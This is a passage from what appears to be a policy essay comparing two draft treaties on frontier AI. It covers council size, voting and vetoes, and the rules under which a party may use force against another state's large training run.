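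Its defenders can reply that D has no vote over frontier AI now either. Companies in a few countries decide how much risk everyone bears, and a treaty that restrained them could leave D safer even if two governments ran it. Scher and colleagues say they limited the council to two members so that the agreement could adapt quickly. They add that other states could negotiate for seats. The Netherlands and South Korea would have strong cases because the chip embargo could not work without them, but Kenya would have much less to bargain with.

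*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, the version from If Anyone Builds It, gives other states considerably more say. Its council has 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten states elected with regard to geography. Most decisions need only a majority and no member has a veto, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. Every party also has one vote in a yearly conference that sets policy and the budget. D could join without giving up much and have a say in both bodies.

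The larger council would not resolve the question of force, because Article XII is almost the same in both versions. One party could still attack first and face review later, though it could no longer veto the outcome of that review. Requiring a vote before any attack would be a stronger safeguard. But the United States and China would probably resist letting smaller states forbid an attack they considered necessary, and C could complete a 10²⁶ run on 100,000 chips in 12 days while the members debated.

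The treaty could deal with that problem by setting different rules for reversible and irreversible measures. A could stop chip deliveries and cut off rented computing as soon as it had evidence, but a strike would require the Security Council's approval. The treaty could also give non-parties near the target the right to speak before the vote and to claim compensation afterwards. These limits would sometimes prevent an attack that might have worked, most obviously if C or one of its allies was a permanent member of the Council and could veto the strike.
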